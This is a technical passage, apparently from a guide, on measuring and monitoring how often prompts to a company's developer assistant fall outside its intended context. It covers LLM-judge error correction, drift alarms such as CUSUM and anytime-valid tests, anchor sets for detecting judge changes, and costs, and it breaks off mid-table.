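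Lee and colleagues also compare two ways to estimate the share of prompts that are out of context. An operator with human labels can use them to correct the judge's estimate, or can skip the judge and count how many of the labelled prompts are out of context. By their formula, a judge with sensitivity and specificity of 86% gives the more precise estimate only if between 37% and 63% of prompts are out of context. If only 2% are out of context, specificity would have to reach about 98.8% for the judge to improve the estimate.

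*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) combines the two sources differently. It takes the judge's flagged rate in all the traffic and subtracts the judge's average error in a labelled random sample. If the judge flags 15.4% of all traffic, and in a sample of 1,000 it flags 160 prompts while people flag 22, the estimate is 15.4 − (16.0 − 2.2), or 1.6%. A refined version, PPI++, starts from people's rate and lets the judge adjust it:

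estimated rate = people's rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in all traffic − judge's rate in the sample)

With λ = 0 the judge has no influence, and with λ = 1 the result is the same as PPI's. The software sets λ to the value that gives the most precise estimate. For this judge at 2% prevalence, that value is about 0.11, which gives 2.1%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these methods on people's choices between chatbot answers, with a tenth of the data labelled. The 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide for PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen. Their data were fairly evenly split, unlike the traffic of most assistants. The published formulas give these margins of error for 1,000 random labels and a judge with sensitivity and specificity of 0.86:

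| Method | 2% out of context | 50% out of context |
|---|---|---|
| People's labels alone | ±0.9 points | ±3.1 points |
| PPI | ±2.2 points | ±2.3 points |
| PPI++ | ±0.8 points | ±2.2 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±3.0 points | ±3.0 points |

When out-of-context prompts are rare, this judge adds almost nothing to the labels, and two of the methods make the estimate much worse. A more specific judge would help more. Using the judge's scores to decide which prompts people should label, as in the 600-label example, can also reduce the margin considerably.

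### When the error rates shift

PPI++ looks like the best choice only while the labels are recent. Suppose the operator labels prompts in January, when 2% are out of context, and reuses those labels in March, when the true rate is 4%. The judge now flags 16.9% of prompts. PPI estimates the true rate at 3.4%, and PPI++ with a λ of 0.11 estimates it at 2.2%, missing nearly the whole rise. Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 4%. Lee and colleagues prefer it because it requires only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

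The judge's error rates may well change. If the new out-of-context prompts are mostly like the laptop question and sensitivity falls to 0.60, the judge will flag 15.8% in March and the correction will return 2.6%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how much error rates can vary with what the judge is reading. When Mistral Large judged two models' answers to the same biology questions, its J was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Using a single set of error rates for both models made the better one look worse, with apparent confidence. In one of Fiedler's simulations, where J was low and differed strongly between models, the corrected comparison was less accurate than the raw one.

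Such mistakes grow in proportion to 1/J, so a correction is most dangerous when the judge is poor. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each group before sharing error rates between them. In drift monitoring, each period is a group, so each period needs some new human labels. If people label a new random sample each period, PPI++ is safe again, though at low prevalence the human labels alone are nearly as good as PPI++.

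### Statistics that don't measure the judge

Measuring the judge's quality from its output alone would avoid the slow work of labelling. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) tested three statistics that do this, all borrowed from the theory behind school and professional exams. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged answers to science questions against ten-point checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known exactly. Across the 180 answers for which the judge gave usable output, 4.72% of its verdicts were wrong.

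The Kuder–Richardson coefficient (KR-20) measures whether answers that meet one checklist point also tend to meet the others. It does not measure the judge's reliability. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so a perfect judge would have scored almost the same. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers varied in quality.

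The dependability index compares average squared distances from a pass mark. Because it lies between 0 and 1, it can easily be mistaken for the probability that a pass-or-fail decision is correct. At four pass marks, the judge's decisions were correct 90% to 96% of the time, but the index was 0.22 to 0.38 lower than the accuracy. Even for the correct verdicts, which contain no errors, the index was only 0.54 to 0.68.

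Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates how often a pass or fail result would match the result on a much larger set of similar checklist points. It counts the choice of checklist points as a source of error, so even correct verdicts had an estimated accuracy of 0.75 to 0.85. At a pass mark of five points, the estimate was 0.81 for the judge and 0.78 for the correct verdicts, so it can't be read as a measure of how closely the judge matches the correct verdicts.

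Zhu used one judge and 13 groups of related answers, so the exact figures won't apply elsewhere. The argument still holds, because verdicts from one judge with one prompt aren't enough to separate the judge's errors from differences between the answers. Those differences also affect marginal reliability, for which Choi and colleagues set a minimum of 0.70. If nearly all the prompts are plain coding questions, quality hardly varies, and even a good judge could score below 0.70.

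Measured against the correct verdicts, the judge accepted 10.4% of the points that an answer lacked and rejected only 0.1% of those it contained. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so Zhu could tell which lines to rewrite. An operator can likewise count errors separately for each exclusion in the statement of intended context.

### Choosing a judge and documenting the check

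Commey advises operators to validate judge scores against a representative sample of human labels, and always to use a judge from a different model family than the system it scores. Everything in this section supports the advice about labels, but the advice about families has weaker support. Commey puts self-preference at 10% to 25%, describing such figures as approximate values from the literature or rules of thumb, and Żatuchin found a much smaller effect. A different family is a sensible default, but operators should use a judge from the same family if it does clearly better on their labelled prompts.

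Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, offer a template for recording all this. It has 45 questions on five cards, which an operator could fill in for the developer assistant as follows:

| Card | What to record |
|---|---|
| Context | Who uses the assistant, where the prompts came from, and who will read the results |
| Evaluation criteria | The statement of intended context, how the operator settled borderline cases, and what the criterion misses |
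| Prototyping | The judges and prompts tried, their results, the hard cases included, and the rule for when to stop |
| Pipeline | The model version, full prompt, settings, cost, and calculation of the score |
| Evaluation | The two-by-two table with intervals, agreement between people, known limits, and harm that wrong scores could cause |

Someone who keeps editing the judge's instructions until the results look good will eventually fit them to the quirks of the labelled prompts. Chehbouni and colleagues set no pass mark, because what counts as good enough depends on the task. An operator could, for example, decide in advance to stop once the lower end of the interval for sensitivity is above 75% and the judge raises fewer than 50 false flags a day.

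They also criticise treating a judge as validated because it did well in an earlier study of something else. For example, G-Eval's results on news summaries don't validate it for checking whether an assistant stays within its intended context. An operator who adds a second assistant, say for the sales team, needs a new statement and a new set of labels, even if the judge model and software stay the same.

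## Turning scores into a drift alarm

Context scores can help an operator deal with a single out-of-context prompt, such as one about a letter to a landlord, and notice when users as a whole have started to ask for different things.

### Single prompts and the traffic as a whole

IBM's *Run-time Monitoring* describes guardrails and continuous monitoring as separate tools, and an operator can use either without the other. Guardrails check every prompt and answer before the user gets a reply, and block any that break a limit. Continuous monitoring runs separately, often on a schedule, and looks for trends.

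A guardrail has to judge each prompt quickly and correctly, because a false flag interrupts someone's work. A traffic monitor can run a few hours late on a sample of prompts, and it can tolerate a fair number of wrong scores as long as the judge's error rates stay steady. For a coding assistant, the monitor is probably more useful, since an occasional off-topic request, such as a letter to a landlord, does little harm.

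Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, describe a system at the US retailer Target in which an LLM judge scores product recommendations from 1 to 10. Low scores produce alerts for people to review, and a separate check compares average scores over time. Experts reviewed 116 of the low-score alerts and found 98 worth acting on, although only 65 met the strict definition of a bad recommendation.

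### A rolling average

According to *Who Drifted* (2026), the usual dashboard tracks a rolling mean of the judge's scores, such as the mean of the latest 200. GAF-Guard also uses a rolling mean.

Here is an example with invented numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1, in-context prompts average 0.85 and out-of-context prompts average 0.10, both with a standard deviation of 0.15. If the out-of-context share rises from 2% to 10%, the overall mean falls by 0.06:

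- **Before:** 0.98 × 0.85 + 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.835
- **After:** 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.775

The fall is noticeable only if it is large compared with how much the average moves by chance. Before the change, single scores have a standard deviation of about 0.18, so the average of 200 has a standard error of 0.18 / √200, or about 0.013. The fall is about 4.6 standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance. With a window of 20, the standard error is 0.041 and the same fall is only about 1.5 standard errors, which often happens by chance. One stray prompt has little effect in the larger window, because replacing a typical in-context score with a typical out-of-context one moves the average by 0.75 / 200, or less than 0.004.

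A common rule is to raise an alarm when the average is more than three standard errors from its normal level. The table applies this rule to an assistant whose operator scores 200 prompts a day.

| Prompts in window | Time to fill | Lower limit | Out-of-context share that brings the mean to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.4 hours | 0.712 | 18.4% |
| 200 | 1 day | 0.796 | 7.2% |
| 2,000 | 10 days | 0.823 | 3.6% |

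If the share is 10%, a full window of 200 falls below its limit about 87% of the time, and a window of 20 does so only about 15% of the time. A longer window detects smaller changes but takes longer to fill with new prompts.

The limit has to come from the assistant's own scores. If the operator used DeepEval's default pass mark of 0.5 as the limit for the average, the alarm would not go off until the out-of-context share reached 47%.

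### What to score and what to plot

The prompts in the window should be a random sample of the traffic, because prompts that users complained about would not represent the rest. At Target, Nesen and colleagues sample popular products more often but guarantee some coverage of rare ones. They point out that the resulting averages describe this weighted sample, not the whole catalogue. An operator who takes extra prompts from a small department has to reduce their weight to match the department's share of traffic when calculating an overall average.

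Prompts and answers need separate charts. The sampling rate determines how quickly the window fills. Scoring 2% of 10,000 daily prompts fills a window of 200 in a day, and scoring 20% fills it in about two and a half hours.

The share of prompts scoring below a threshold can be a better number to plot than the mean. Suppose that 1% of in-context prompts and nearly all out-of-context prompts score below 0.5. When the out-of-context share rises from 2% to 10%, the share of prompts below 0.5 rises from about 3% to 11%. In a window of 200 prompts, that rise is about 6.6 standard errors, compared with 4.6 for the mean. The share below the threshold is therefore better at detecting an increase in landlord letters. The mean is better at detecting a change from pure coding questions to mixed requests if scores fall from 0.95 to 0.70, because both scores are above the threshold.

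Either number can also stay the same when a full histogram of the scores would show a change. If, for example, developers started writing longer prompts and this raised in-context scores to 0.917 just as the out-of-context share reached 10%, the mean would stay at 0.835.

Some monitors therefore compare whole distributions. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) describes one that tracks the mix of topics with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they become less alike. By default, the monitor regroups the topics when the divergence passes 0.05. The paper leaves testing this rule on real traffic to future work. The default seems too high for context checks, because the example's rise from 2% to 10% gives a divergence of only about 0.02 when prompts are split into those scoring below and above 0.5.

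Privacy rules may prevent an operator from keeping the prompts. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) reports on a system that monitors structured descriptions of the data instead, for an application with hundreds of millions of users. An operator could similarly keep only each prompt's score, department and date, but then nobody could read the prompts to find out why the scores had changed.

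### The baseline

The baseline is the period that represents normal use. It should contain many more prompts than one window, because its average is uncertain too. With a baseline of only 200 prompts, the fall of 0.06 is about 3.3 standard errors instead of 4.6. With 2,000 prompts, it is about 4.4. The baseline should also cover whole weeks, in case people use the assistant differently on different days of the week. Someone should label a sample of it to confirm that the traffic was normal.

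An operator can compare the latest scores with those from the previous period or with the original baseline. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) gives formulas for both. Comparing with the previous period allows for legitimate change but can miss a slow decline.

Target's system is a useful example because Nesen and colleagues publish its settings. It runs every four hours and makes two comparisons for each recommendation strategy:

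- **Abrupt change:** the current run against the last 7 days. A fall of 1.5 points in the mean score, or a rise of 15 percentage points in the share of low scores, triggers a warning.
- **Gradual change:** the last 7 days against the last 30. A fall of 1 point, or a rise of 10 percentage points, triggers a warning.

Larger changes trigger a critical alert. A sudden rise of 2 points in the mean also triggers an alert, because it more likely comes from faulty data than from better recommendations.

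Both baselines move with the data. The middle of a 7-day window is only 11.5 days later than the middle of a 30-day window, so a steady decline has to reach about 2.6 points a month before the gap between them is 1 point. Suppose a coding assistant used the same settings and its out-of-context share rose by two percentage points a month, from 2% to 26% over a year. The gap between the two windows would never be much more than 0.8 percentage points. Even a sudden rise from 2% to 10% would be too small to trigger a warning. These settings may suit Target, where 28% of recommendations scored low in one production run, but they are far too loose for an assistant whose out-of-context share is 2%.

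A fixed baseline would detect the slow rise in about a month with a window of 2,000, but it keeps raising alarms after a legitimate change, such as the company adopting a new programming language. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt found the same trade-off in simulations of interacting AI agents and conjectured that no monitor can avoid it (*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026). A sensible compromise is to keep the baseline fixed and replace it only after someone has read a sample of recent prompts and judged the new pattern acceptable.

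### Changes confined to one group

A pooled average can hide a large change in a small group. Suppose the sales team sends 5% of the prompts, and the share of its prompts that are out of context rises from 2% to 40%. The overall mean falls from 0.835 to 0.821, about 1.1 standard errors in a window of 200 prompts. The sales team's own mean falls from 0.835 to 0.55, about 7 standard errors in a window of 20 prompts.

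Nesen and colleagues found a similar case at Target, where alerts about related products were concentrated among rarely viewed items in a few categories. The cause was an error in the statistics behind one recommendation step. These items made up so little of the traffic that overall clicks and sales could easily have hidden the problem.

Useful groups for a coding assistant include departments, languages and product features such as an "Explain" button. The operator should choose the groups in advance, because anyone who searches through enough of them will find one that looks alarming. Small groups take longer to fill a window with scores. The sales team supplies only ten of the 200 prompts scored each day, so the operator may want to sample that team more heavily.

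### Why repeated tests cause false alarms

An operator might use an ordinary significance test instead of a three-standard-error limit. The test produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if nothing has changed. If the alarm is set at p < 0.05, a single planned test has a 5% chance of a false alarm.

That 5% applies to a single test. If the operator tests a fresh window every day, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Repeatedly testing one growing sample raises the risk less because successive tests share most of their data, but 100 evenly spaced tests still give about a 37% chance of a false alarm. The average fluctuates as scores come in, so an operator who checks after every prompt will test it at its most extreme. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper about online experiments, notes that with unlimited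 data the chance of a false alarm approaches 100%.

The problem persists even when the tests are spaced apart. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated 1,000 surveys with no true effect and tested after every 10 respondents, from 100 to 2,500. The ordinary test produced far more than 5% false positives, while a test designed for repeated checks stayed below 5%.

### Control charts and cumulative sums

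Factories have monitored their production for drift for about a century. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) argues that operators should monitor deployed language models in the same way, using a rule that balances false alarms against delays in detecting drift.

The simplest tool is the Shewhart control chart:

1. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of the daily averages during the baseline.
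2. Draw limits three standard deviations above and below that mean.
3. Plot each new daily average, and investigate any that falls outside the limits.

This chart still raises false alarms, but at a predictable rate. If nothing changes, one point in 370 falls outside the limits on average, so a daily chart raises about one false alarm a year. Twenty charts for twenty groups would raise about twenty a year, so the operator may want wider limits on each.

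The Shewhart chart is slow to detect small changes because it judges each point alone. A *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations until they become convincing. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, explains the method, and ISO has published an international standard for it. To detect a fall, the operator converts each daily average *x* into standard units and updates a running total:

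y = (x − baseline mean) / baseline standard deviation

new total = max(0, old total − y − k)

A day below the baseline makes y negative, which increases the total. The allowance *k* is half the size of the change the operator wants to detect, and it stops ordinary variation from building up. The total can't go below zero, so past good days don't offset a current decline. A common choice is k = 0.5, with an alarm when the total passes 5.

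Suppose the out-of-context share doubles from 2% to 4%. With a baseline mean of 0.835 and a standard deviation of 0.013, six invented daily averages give these totals:

| Day | Average score | y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.822 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.809 | −2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.828 | −0.54 | 2.04 |
| 4 | 0.815 | −1.54 | 3.08 |
| 5 | 0.822 | −1.00 | 3.58 |
| 6 | 0.809 | −2.00 | 5.08 |

The CUSUM raises an alarm on day 6. None of the six averages is below 0.796, so a Shewhart chart would not have raised one. The total was last at zero just before day 1, which is the best guess at when the change began. The six days average about 0.8175, which implies an out-of-context share of (0.85 − 0.8175) / 0.75, or 4.3%.

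An *exponentially weighted moving average* (EWMA) is a third option. Each day's value is a blend of the new average and the previous value, for example 20% and 80%, so older days gradually lose influence. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares how many points each chart needs on average before it raises an alarm:

| Change, in standard deviations of a point | Shewhart | CUSUM | EWMA |
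|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

For the coding assistant, a change of one standard deviation is a rise in the out-of-context share from 2% to about 3.7%. The CUSUM would detect this in about ten days and the Shewhart chart in about six weeks, and the CUSUM also raises fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster for large, sudden changes, so many factories run both. An operator who wants only one chart should probably use the CUSUM, since small changes are harder for people to notice.

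These figures assume that scores are independent, but scores from the same conversation aren't. Suppose a window of 200 prompts comes from 40 conversations of five prompts each, and scores within a conversation have a correlation of 0.5. The standard error then grows by a factor of √(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, so the fall of 4.6 standard errors becomes a fall of 2.7. The operator can sample one prompt per conversation, or base the limits on how much the daily averages varied during the baseline instead of on the formula. The second method also allows for other causes of variation, such as a deadline that affects everyone's questions on the same day.

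### Tests that allow continuous checking

An *anytime-valid* test keeps its stated error rate no matter how often someone checks the results. Many such tests use an *e-value*, which *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) defines as a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if nothing has changed.

The alarm can be thought of as a series of bets. The operator starts with an imaginary $1 and bets on each prompt that the share of low scores has risen. If the share hasn't risen, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. An alarm set to go off at $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever going off falsely, even if the operator checks after every prompt for years.

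Suppose 3% of prompts normally score below 0.5, and the operator wants to detect a rise to 11%. Each low score multiplies the money by 0.11 / 0.03, or about 3.67, and each other score multiplies it by 0.89 / 0.97, or about 0.92. If the share of low scores is still 3%, the average multiplier is 0.03 × 3.67 + 0.97 × 0.92, which is 1 before rounding. After 60 prompts with six low scores, the money is about $23 and the alarm goes off. With two low scores, it would be about 9 cents. If the share really is 11%, the alarm goes off after roughly 50 prompts on average.

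This test has a serious weakness for long-term monitoring because the money shrinks almost to nothing during a quiet year and must all be won back after a later change before the alarm can sound. The remedy is to top the money up to $1 before the next bet whenever it falls below that. This is a form of CUSUM, since taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Topping up loses the lifetime guarantee, but setting the alarm at $73,000 keeps false alarms at least 73,000 prompts apart on average, or one year at 200 prompts a day. A rise to 11% would still trigger the alarm in under 200 prompts on average.

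The guarantee assumes that during normal use the chance of a low score never exceeds 3%, whatever the earlier scores were. A user who spends an afternoon on letters to a landlord breaks that assumption, because one low score then makes another more likely. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines a similar failure in forecasting models, where dependence between the scores undermines the monitor. Sampling one prompt per conversation also helps with this problem.

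### Adding human labels to the alarm

Judge drift can also set off any of these alarms. Csillag and colleagues guard against this by applying prediction-powered inference to e-values. The software settles the bet on every prompt using the judge's label. When a person also labels a randomly chosen prompt, the software corrects the bet by the difference between the results from the two labels, divided by the chance of choosing that prompt. On average, these corrections make the bet as fair as if people had labelled every prompt.

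The method limits the size of the bets because large bets combined with large corrections could make the money negative. The multipliers in the example above would therefore require people to label at least 75% of the prompts. If they labelled only 10%, the bets would have to be much smaller. Reaching $20 at an 11% share would then take at least 360 prompts on average, even if the judge never made a mistake. People would still need to label only about 36 of those prompts.

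*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method on a language model that answered questions. At each step the monitor received one item labelled by a human and 15 labelled by another model. The researchers introduced harder questions at step 200, and the average error rate since the start passed the permitted level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, or about step 450 when GPT-4.1 supplied the model labels. With human labels alone, it came at about step 530. False alarms stayed below the target rate.

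The gain is modest, and late changes are hard to detect because the method's error rate is an average over the whole time since monitoring began. If the out-of-context share is 2% for a year and then jumps to 10%, the average takes another 122 days to reach 4%. An operator could restart the average every month, but each restart would add a new chance of a false alarm. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses betting to monitor risk as the data change, which may suit sudden changes better.

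For most operators, a CUSUM of daily averages plus a small batch of new human labels each month is probably enough. Anytime-valid tests are worth the extra work when an alarm has serious consequences, such as switching off a feature, and someone will have to defend the false-alarm rate.

### Scheduling the judge

IBM's *Creating custom evaluations with LLM as a judge* describes how to schedule a judge in watsonx.governance, the company's monitoring product:

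1. The operator creates a metric, writes the judge's prompt and gives each possible verdict a value. For intended context these could be 1 for "in context", 0.5 for "mixed" and 0 for "out of context".
2. The operator chooses a judge model, an evaluation interval and a threshold, and selects logged traffic or feedback data as the source.
3. At each interval, the software reads the data, scores each record and combines the scores into one result.
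4. A chart displays the results over time, and clicking on a point opens the individual records behind it.

Each value is assigned to a whole verdict, so this apparently isn't G-Eval's probability-weighted score. If the operator calculates the threshold from a baseline, it can serve as the lower limit of a control chart. To run a CUSUM, the operator would need to write a few lines of code outside the product that use the results from each run.

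Scoring once a day is reasonable for a coding assistant. Scoring every hour would detect a sudden change sooner, but only if enough prompts arrived each hour.

### What it costs

The judge's daily cost is easy to calculate:

cost = requests × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

Prices vary widely between models, so the example uses invented prices of $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. For each prompt, the judge reads 800 tokens, including the statement of intended context and the evaluation steps, and writes five tokens. Each request then costs about $0.0008.

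| Plan for 10,000 prompts a day | Requests a day | Cost for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Score 200 prompts once | 200 | $5 |
| Score 2,000 prompts once | 2,000 | $50 |
| Score every prompt once | 10,000 | $250 |
| Score every prompt 20 times | 200,000 | $4,950 |

If the judge also writes 300 tokens of reasoning, each request costs nearly three times as much. At these prices, human labels will cost more than judging a daily sample. If two people each label 100 prompts a month, at 30 seconds per prompt and $40 an hour, the labels cost about $67 a month, compared with $5 a month for scoring 200 prompts a day.

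## Finding the cause of an alarm

A drift alarm shows that scores have fallen, but not why. Users may be asking for new things, or someone may have changed the assistant's model or instructions. The judge may also have changed, or it may be unchanged but wrong about kinds of prompt that nobody tested it on. An operator who mistakes the cause might block staff who are doing nothing new, or dismiss a real change in use as a fault in the judge.

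### Evidence for each cause

The way people use a product can change quickly. After Anthropic released its coding tool Claude Code in 2025, people who had never opened a command line used it to organise folders and write spreadsheet formulas (Anthropic, *How people are using Claude Cowork*, 2026). *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) measures such changes in WildChat, a collection of real prompts to OpenAI models. Its main measure, MAUVE, falls towards 0 as two sets of texts become less alike. MAUVE averaged 0.54 for prompts from different periods but 0.05 for prompts from different places, so opening an office in a new place may change the prompts more than months of ordinary use.

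A change to the assistant mainly affects its answers and can be hard to spot. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three product changes caused the complaints, although the underlying models stayed the same. One was an instruction to write less, which Anthropic added on 16 April 2026 and removed on 20 April because it hurt coding quality. Each change affected different users at different times. The complaints at first looked like normal variation, and Anthropic's own tests didn't reproduce the problems. A new instruction could also make an assistant start answering out-of-context requests.

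The table shows what an operator would expect to find in each case.

| Cause | Prompt scores | Answer scores | New scores for old labelled prompts | People's labels for new traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users ask for new things | Fall | Fall if the assistant complies | Same | More prompts out of context |
| Assistant's model or instructions changed | Same | Fall | Same | More answers out of context |
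| Judge changed | Rise or fall | Rise or fall | Different | Same as before |
| Judge meets untested cases | Unpredictable | Unpredictable | Same | Disagree with the judge |

The last two rows are the two forms of judge drift. Either can occur alongside a real change in use, so finding one cause doesn't rule out another.

### Testing whether the judge has changed

*Who Drifted*, a study by Yitao Li, offers a way to tell a changed judge from a changed system. At regular intervals, the current judge rescores an *anchor set*, a fixed collection of items that people have already scored. The items and the human scores stay the same, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores shifts by more than chance would explain, the judge must have changed.

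Li's monitor runs two tests side by side. The first covers the traffic. A cheap judge scores every item, a stronger judge scores about 30% of them, and the test raises an alarm if quality falls. The second covers the anchors. At every fifth item, the software picks one of 200 anchors at random, gets a score from the strong judge and calculates the gap:

g = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2

Both scores lie between 0 and 1, so g does too, and g is 0.5 when the two scores are equal. The baseline is the original judge's average g over all the anchors.

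The second test uses anytime-valid bets like those in the previous section. To detect a harsher judge, the software multiplies the starting $1 after each anchor by

1 + λ × (baseline − g)

where λ is the size of the bet. Suppose the baseline is 0.525 and λ is 0.5. If people gave an anchor 0.75 and the judge now gives it 0.50, then g is 0.375 and the money grows by 7.5%. If the judge gives it 1.00, g is 0.625 and the money shrinks by 5%. A second bet with the opposite sign detects a more lenient judge.

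Li's main data had five quality scores with two bets on each, or ten bets in total. Raising an alarm when any bet reaches $100 keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 10%. An operator with a single context score would need only two bets and could set the alarm at $20 with the same limit.

The software then combines the two tests into one of three verdicts:

- **None:** neither test has raised an alarm.
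- **Judge:** the anchor test has raised an alarm, and the traffic test either hasn't or did so no more than a set number of items earlier.
- **System:** the traffic test has raised an alarm, and the anchor test hasn't followed within that number of items.

The waiting period, which Li calls a guard window, is there because a harsher judge also lowers the traffic scores and may set off the traffic alarm first. If the judge and the system have both changed, the correct verdict is "judge", because the operator can't trust the traffic scores until someone has checked the judge.

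The "system" verdict covers anything that lowers the scores of new items without changing the scores of the anchors, including users asking for new things. An operator who gets this verdict still has to compare the prompt and answer charts.

### What the study found

Li tested the method on 1,498 chatbot answers that people had rated for qualities such as helpfulness. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items with a change at item 300, and each condition had 60 runs.

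One experiment replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised four of the five average scores by 0.02 to 0.07. The anchor test detected the change in all 60 runs, after a median of 498 items, or about 100 anchor scores. With only 50 anchors and a new score every 20 items, it detected the change in 4 of 60 runs. The verdict was never "system", but partly because the traffic test detects only falling scores and the new judge mostly raised them.

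A harder test gave the original judge a stricter prompt, which lowered four of the five average scores by 0.04 to 0.15, enough to set off false traffic alarms. In 60 runs only the judge changed, and in another 60 the system also got worse. With a guard window of 50 items, the verdict was wrongly "system" in 29 of these 120 runs. A window of 300 items reduced that to 10, and the other 110 verdicts were correct. The longer window delays a "system" verdict by a day and a half at 200 scored prompts a day, but it didn't increase false "judge" verdicts.

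The method was less good at detecting when the system had got worse. When only the system changed, the verdict was "system" in 41 of 60 runs, "none" in 17 and "judge" in 2.

Li also tried a rolling z-test, which the study describes as the usual industry practice. It compares the latest gaps with the baseline after every new anchor score. The z-test raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing changed, compared with 3% for the betting test. Its rate was so high because of the repeated testing described in the previous section.

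With the same settings, the results mostly held on a second dataset of 1,498 summaries. The anchor test detected the new model version in 50 of 60 runs. With the 300-item window, the verdict on the stricter prompt was correct in all 120 runs (the results table lists 120, but the abstract lists 240). The stricter prompt lowered scores more on the summaries than on the first dataset, which made the change easier to detect. The z-test raised false alarms on 67% of the unchanged streams.

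Another experiment tested whether to monitor topics separately, using a fall in quality that affected only the helpfulness of creative writing. A traffic test that pooled all topics missed a mild fall in every run, even when the strong judge scored 30% of items. Separate tests for each topic missed it in about 28% of runs at the same sampling rate. The anchor test still pools all topics, so it could miss a judge change that affects only one of them.

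The main set-up cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every item, with the anchors accounting for 20 percentage points of that. A cheaper version cost 21% as much but missed most drops in quality. These figures cover only the judges' fees. The operator also has to pay people to label the anchors.

Anchor labels can go out of date if the operator's standards change, and Li doesn't claim that the bets or the verdict rule are the best possible. All the streams in the study had the same length, and the change always came at the same point. Most importantly for this use, Li tested quality scores, not context scores. An operator can run a simple trial by giving the judge a stricter prompt and checking whether the anchor test raises an alarm.

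### How the judge has changed

Once the anchors show that the judge has changed, the operator needs to know how, because an average can hide the most serious changes. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared old and new versions of several judges on research proposals and found three kinds of change:

| Change | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Scores shift up or down | Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations | Correct the scores using the anchors |
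| Items change order | Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones | Keep the old judge, or score the old items again |
| Scores become nearly identical | Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score | Don't use the new judge |

Differences in opposite directions largely cancelled out, so Gemma's average on the main set of proposals changed by only 0.11 standard deviations, which could be chance. An operator who looked only at the change in the average might have accepted the new judge.

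Zhang and Yang suggest running a check of about 200 judge calls before switching judge models. They tested it on a switch from GPT-5.4, DeepEval's default judge, to GPT-5.5, which was stricter. On a larger set of proposals, the two versions disagreed on 33% of pass-or-fail decisions. Correcting the scores with the anchors reduced this to 19%, which is still a lot for a context monitor.

One warning sign is that more than half of the scores are identical. This would be normal in an assistant's traffic, where most prompts deserve a 5, so the anchors should include many out-of-context and borderline prompts.

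### When the judge is the same but the prompts are new

Suppose the developer assistant's anchors date from January and cover debugging, laptops and letters to landlords. In March, developers start asking for help writing instructions for AI coding agents. The operator considers this in context, but the judge gives these prompts a 1. Its scores for the anchors don't change, because none of them is about coding agents. Li's rule would return "system", and the operator might conclude that developers had started misusing the assistant. If the judge instead gave high scores to a new kind of out-of-context prompt, there might be no alarm.

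*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness in judges trained to pick the correct answer to a question. The judges were less accurate on questions that weren't in their training data, and most also did poorly on answers from newer, stronger models.

Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, studied how to keep a G-Eval judge accurate as the cases change. They used shopping conversations in German and English that people had rated from 1 to 5 for problems such as bias and toxicity. Each stream had 500 items, and the mix of human scores changed abruptly after item 214. The judges were GPT-5.4 nano and a version of Gemma 4.

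The first prompt came from DeepEval's version of G-Eval. One of its generated steps was to score each response "relative to the others", although the judge apparently received only one. Some of the later improvement may therefore come from replacing a poor prompt.

The software recalibrated the judge by rewriting the judge's prompt using the human scores collected so far. Kleinkop and colleagues tried several methods, including rewriting the instructions or the rubric, adding rules, and choosing examples for the prompt. The table gives the typical error, in points, for GPT-5.4 nano on one type of stream.

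| Method | Before the change | Just after | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
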